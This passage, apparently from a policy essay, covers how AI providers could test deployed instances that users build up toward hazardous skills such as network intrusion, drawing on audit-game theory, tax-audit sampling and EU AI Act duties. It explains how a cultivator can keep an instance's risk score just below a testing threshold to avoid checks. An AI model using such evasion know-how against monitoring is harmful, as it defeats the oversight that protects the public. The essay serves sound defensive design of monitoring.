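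A provider worried that publishing its rules would help cultivators could still publish its testing probabilities and keep secret only which instances are drawn. In *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013), the defender commits to a probability of auditing each target, and the adversary learns these probabilities before picking the target that suits him best. The defender does at least as well this way as when both choose at once. Blocki and colleagues compare this approach to cryptography, where a method should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works.

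The model also shows that a cultivator who knows a rigid threshold can evade it. Suppose a provider tests only instances with a risk score of 9 or more. If the cultivator keeps his instance's score at 8.9, it has no chance of being tested. If the provider shifts 300 of its tests to the 20,000 instances just below the threshold, each has a 1.5% chance of selection. The cultivator would then have to lower the score further to avoid selection, which might slow his work.

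### When the only penalty is a lost account

Blocki and colleagues give the defender a second decision, which is how severely to punish anyone the audits catch. Let $G$ be what a user gains from cultivation if nobody finds out, $L$ what he loses if the provider does, and $p$ the chance that it does. If he gains nothing when caught, cultivation doesn't pay as long as

$$(1-p)\,G \le p\,L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \ge \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

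With 1,000 random tests on a million instances, $p$ is 0.1%, so the loss has to be 999 times the gain. If the 1,000 tests are run on the flagged pool instead, a cultivated instance has a one in two chance of being flagged and, if flagged, about a one in ten chance of being tested. That makes $p$ about 5%, so the loss has to be only about 19 times the gain.

A closed account is a far smaller loss than that. If a user hopes to make $10,000 from an intrusion and replacing the account costs him $200 in money and time, the provider would have to catch him 98% of the time to deter him. The loss is even smaller if he has kept a copy of his files and can soon get back in, as the operator of the banned life-science platform did.

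Deterrence works better on people who have something to lose, such as a penetration tester who depends on her place on a list of approved specialists, or an employee whose company would lose its contract. A state espionage group may hardly notice a closed account. Testing can still interrupt the group's work and show investigators what it was after, but only if it catches the group.

In the model, a harsher penalty also harms the defender, whether or not anyone breaks the rules. Blocki and colleagues give the example of a hospital where high fines for privacy violations create a bad atmosphere and lower productivity. Similarly, a provider that suspended people on weak evidence would drive honest customers towards private storage.

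The 200 random tests in the table are therefore not much of a deterrent, since each instance has a 0.02% chance of being tested. The better reasons to keep them are that they help estimate drift and might reveal a problem nobody suspected.

### Random and targeted tax audits

Tax authorities have run random and targeted checks side by side for many years and measured what each finds. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and targeted audits to collect it. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, report that the IRS randomly selects about 15,000 returns a year and examines them almost line by line. Targeted audits focus on particular issues.

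Henderson and colleagues compared the two approaches by simulating them on real audits for the tax years 2006 to 2014. Because the random programme had already audited every return in their data, they knew what an audit of each one would yield. A simulated tax office chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and learned the results a year later. It always chose at random for the first two years. After that, the "greedy" method picked the returns that a statistical model predicted would yield the most.

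| Method | Underpaid tax found | Audits that found less than $200 | Average error in the estimate for all taxpayers | Spread of that estimate between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Greedy with a 10% random share | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |

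The greedy method found 3.4 times as much unpaid tax as random selection. But its estimate of underpayment among all taxpayers was off by 16.4% on average, because most of the returns it selected were suspicious. When a tenth of the audits were random, the error fell to 6.1% and the unpaid tax found fell by only about 5%. This supports reserving a small share of a testing budget for random instances too.

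*Adaptive bin sampling*, a method that Henderson and colleagues developed, combines the two kinds of audit in one draw. It groups returns by predicted risk, selects riskier groups more often, and then draws a return at random within the group. Because every return has a known chance $p_i$ of selection, the tax office can weight each result $r_i$ by $1/p_i$. Leaving out weights specific to the tax data, the estimated average for all $N$ returns is

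$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{r_i}{p_i}.$$

This removes the bias but makes the estimate less stable, as the last column shows. With a more cautious setting, the method found $40.5 million and the spread fell to 24.5%.

A provider could weight test results from AI instances in the same way. If it ran 200 tests on unflagged instances and 780 on flagged ones, each unflagged result would represent about 4,950 instances and each flagged result about 13. The provider could then combine all 980 results into one estimate of drift without the flagged cases distorting it. The flagged results would hardly improve the estimate's precision, because flagged instances make up only 1% of the service.

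Random checks can also correct mistaken beliefs about where problems lie. The *Enquiry Manual* of HMRC, the British tax authority, lists among the reasons for random enquiries that they cover all parts of the population, "not just those perceived as higher risk". For example, HMRC had estimated that error and fraud made up 5.5% of its small-business scheme for research and development tax relief in 2020–21. After random enquiries, it raised the estimate to 24.4%, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). HMRC acknowledges in its *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* that its understanding was incomplete before the random programme.

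The comparison between tax audits and AI testing is limited because underpaid tax is much more common than cultivated instances. *Who does and doesn't pay taxes*, a study by the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, reports that 36% of randomly audited British taxpayers who filed their own returns had underpaid, some through honest mistakes. An inspector who audits ten people at random will usually find several cases, but a tester would need to check 100,000 random instances to expect to find one that was cultivated. The IRS also uses its random audits to train the model that picks targets. Random tests of AI instances would provide almost no examples of cultivation to learn from, so a provider would have to rely on examples from the red team.

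Tax audits are a closer match for ordinary drift, which may be as common as tax errors, and for the problem of an imperfect test. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), explains that even line-by-line audits miss some evasion, so the IRS raises its estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion to account for it. If that adjustment is right, examiners notice only about 52% of the missing money in the returns they audit. GAO found that the IRS hadn't analysed why examiners miss so much, and recommended that it do so.

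### Legal duties on systems that change after release

European Union law covers AI systems that keep learning, but its most specific rule on them applies only to high-risk systems. The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as assessing job candidates or serving as medical devices. A general coding assistant normally isn't high-risk, even if it becomes very good at network intrusion.

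A high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, it needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification", even if its current user simply keeps using it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may require one. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

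It is unclear how this rule would apply to a cultivated instance of a high-risk system. A provider could argue that whatever users store in memory and skills is a predetermined change, because it planned for those features from the start. But the exception also covers changes in *performance*, and a provider could hardly have determined in advance that one customer's instance would become much better at a hazardous task. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, examines several cases of modification. The closest to cultivation is probably the addition of agentic capabilities to a general-purpose system in a high-risk field.

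The question isn't urgent yet. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026, and the duties on high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu calls this monitoring key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that continue to learn. Monitoring could reveal ordinary drift, and testing a random sample of instances would be one way to monitor.

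Most systems that matter for cultivation run on general-purpose models, which come under different rules. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. According to *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers carry out lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points and a full risk assessment before release. They then monitor the model on the market and reassess the risks before they update the model report the code requires.

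This covers pooled learning fairly well, because a developer that retrains one shared model on everyone's feedback has changed the model, but it covers user-built state much less well. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* explains that the code applies to models, not AI systems, and that the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. When a user adds memory and skills, the system changes but the model's weights stay the same. The developer might still reassess the model if its monitoring shows that users are getting more out of it than expected. But none of these steps appears to require a developer to test an instance that a customer has built up, or to estimate how many exist.

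Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system reaches the market. A provider that planted instances among its customers would be testing a product already on sale, so it probably couldn't rely on that exemption.

In the essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez argues that AI governance frameworks, including the EU's, assume a line between development and deployment that learning systems blur. He suggests that regulators could require logs of what a model learns after release, or set *drift bounds*, which would limit how far a deployed model may move from the state that evaluators tested. Exceeding the limit would trigger a new evaluation. He is writing about learning in the weights, but a regulator could extend both ideas to stored memory and skills. A random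 sample would be enough to check a bound on average drift, but ten cultivated instances in a million would barely change the average. A bound on each instance would cover them, but only if the provider measured every instance.
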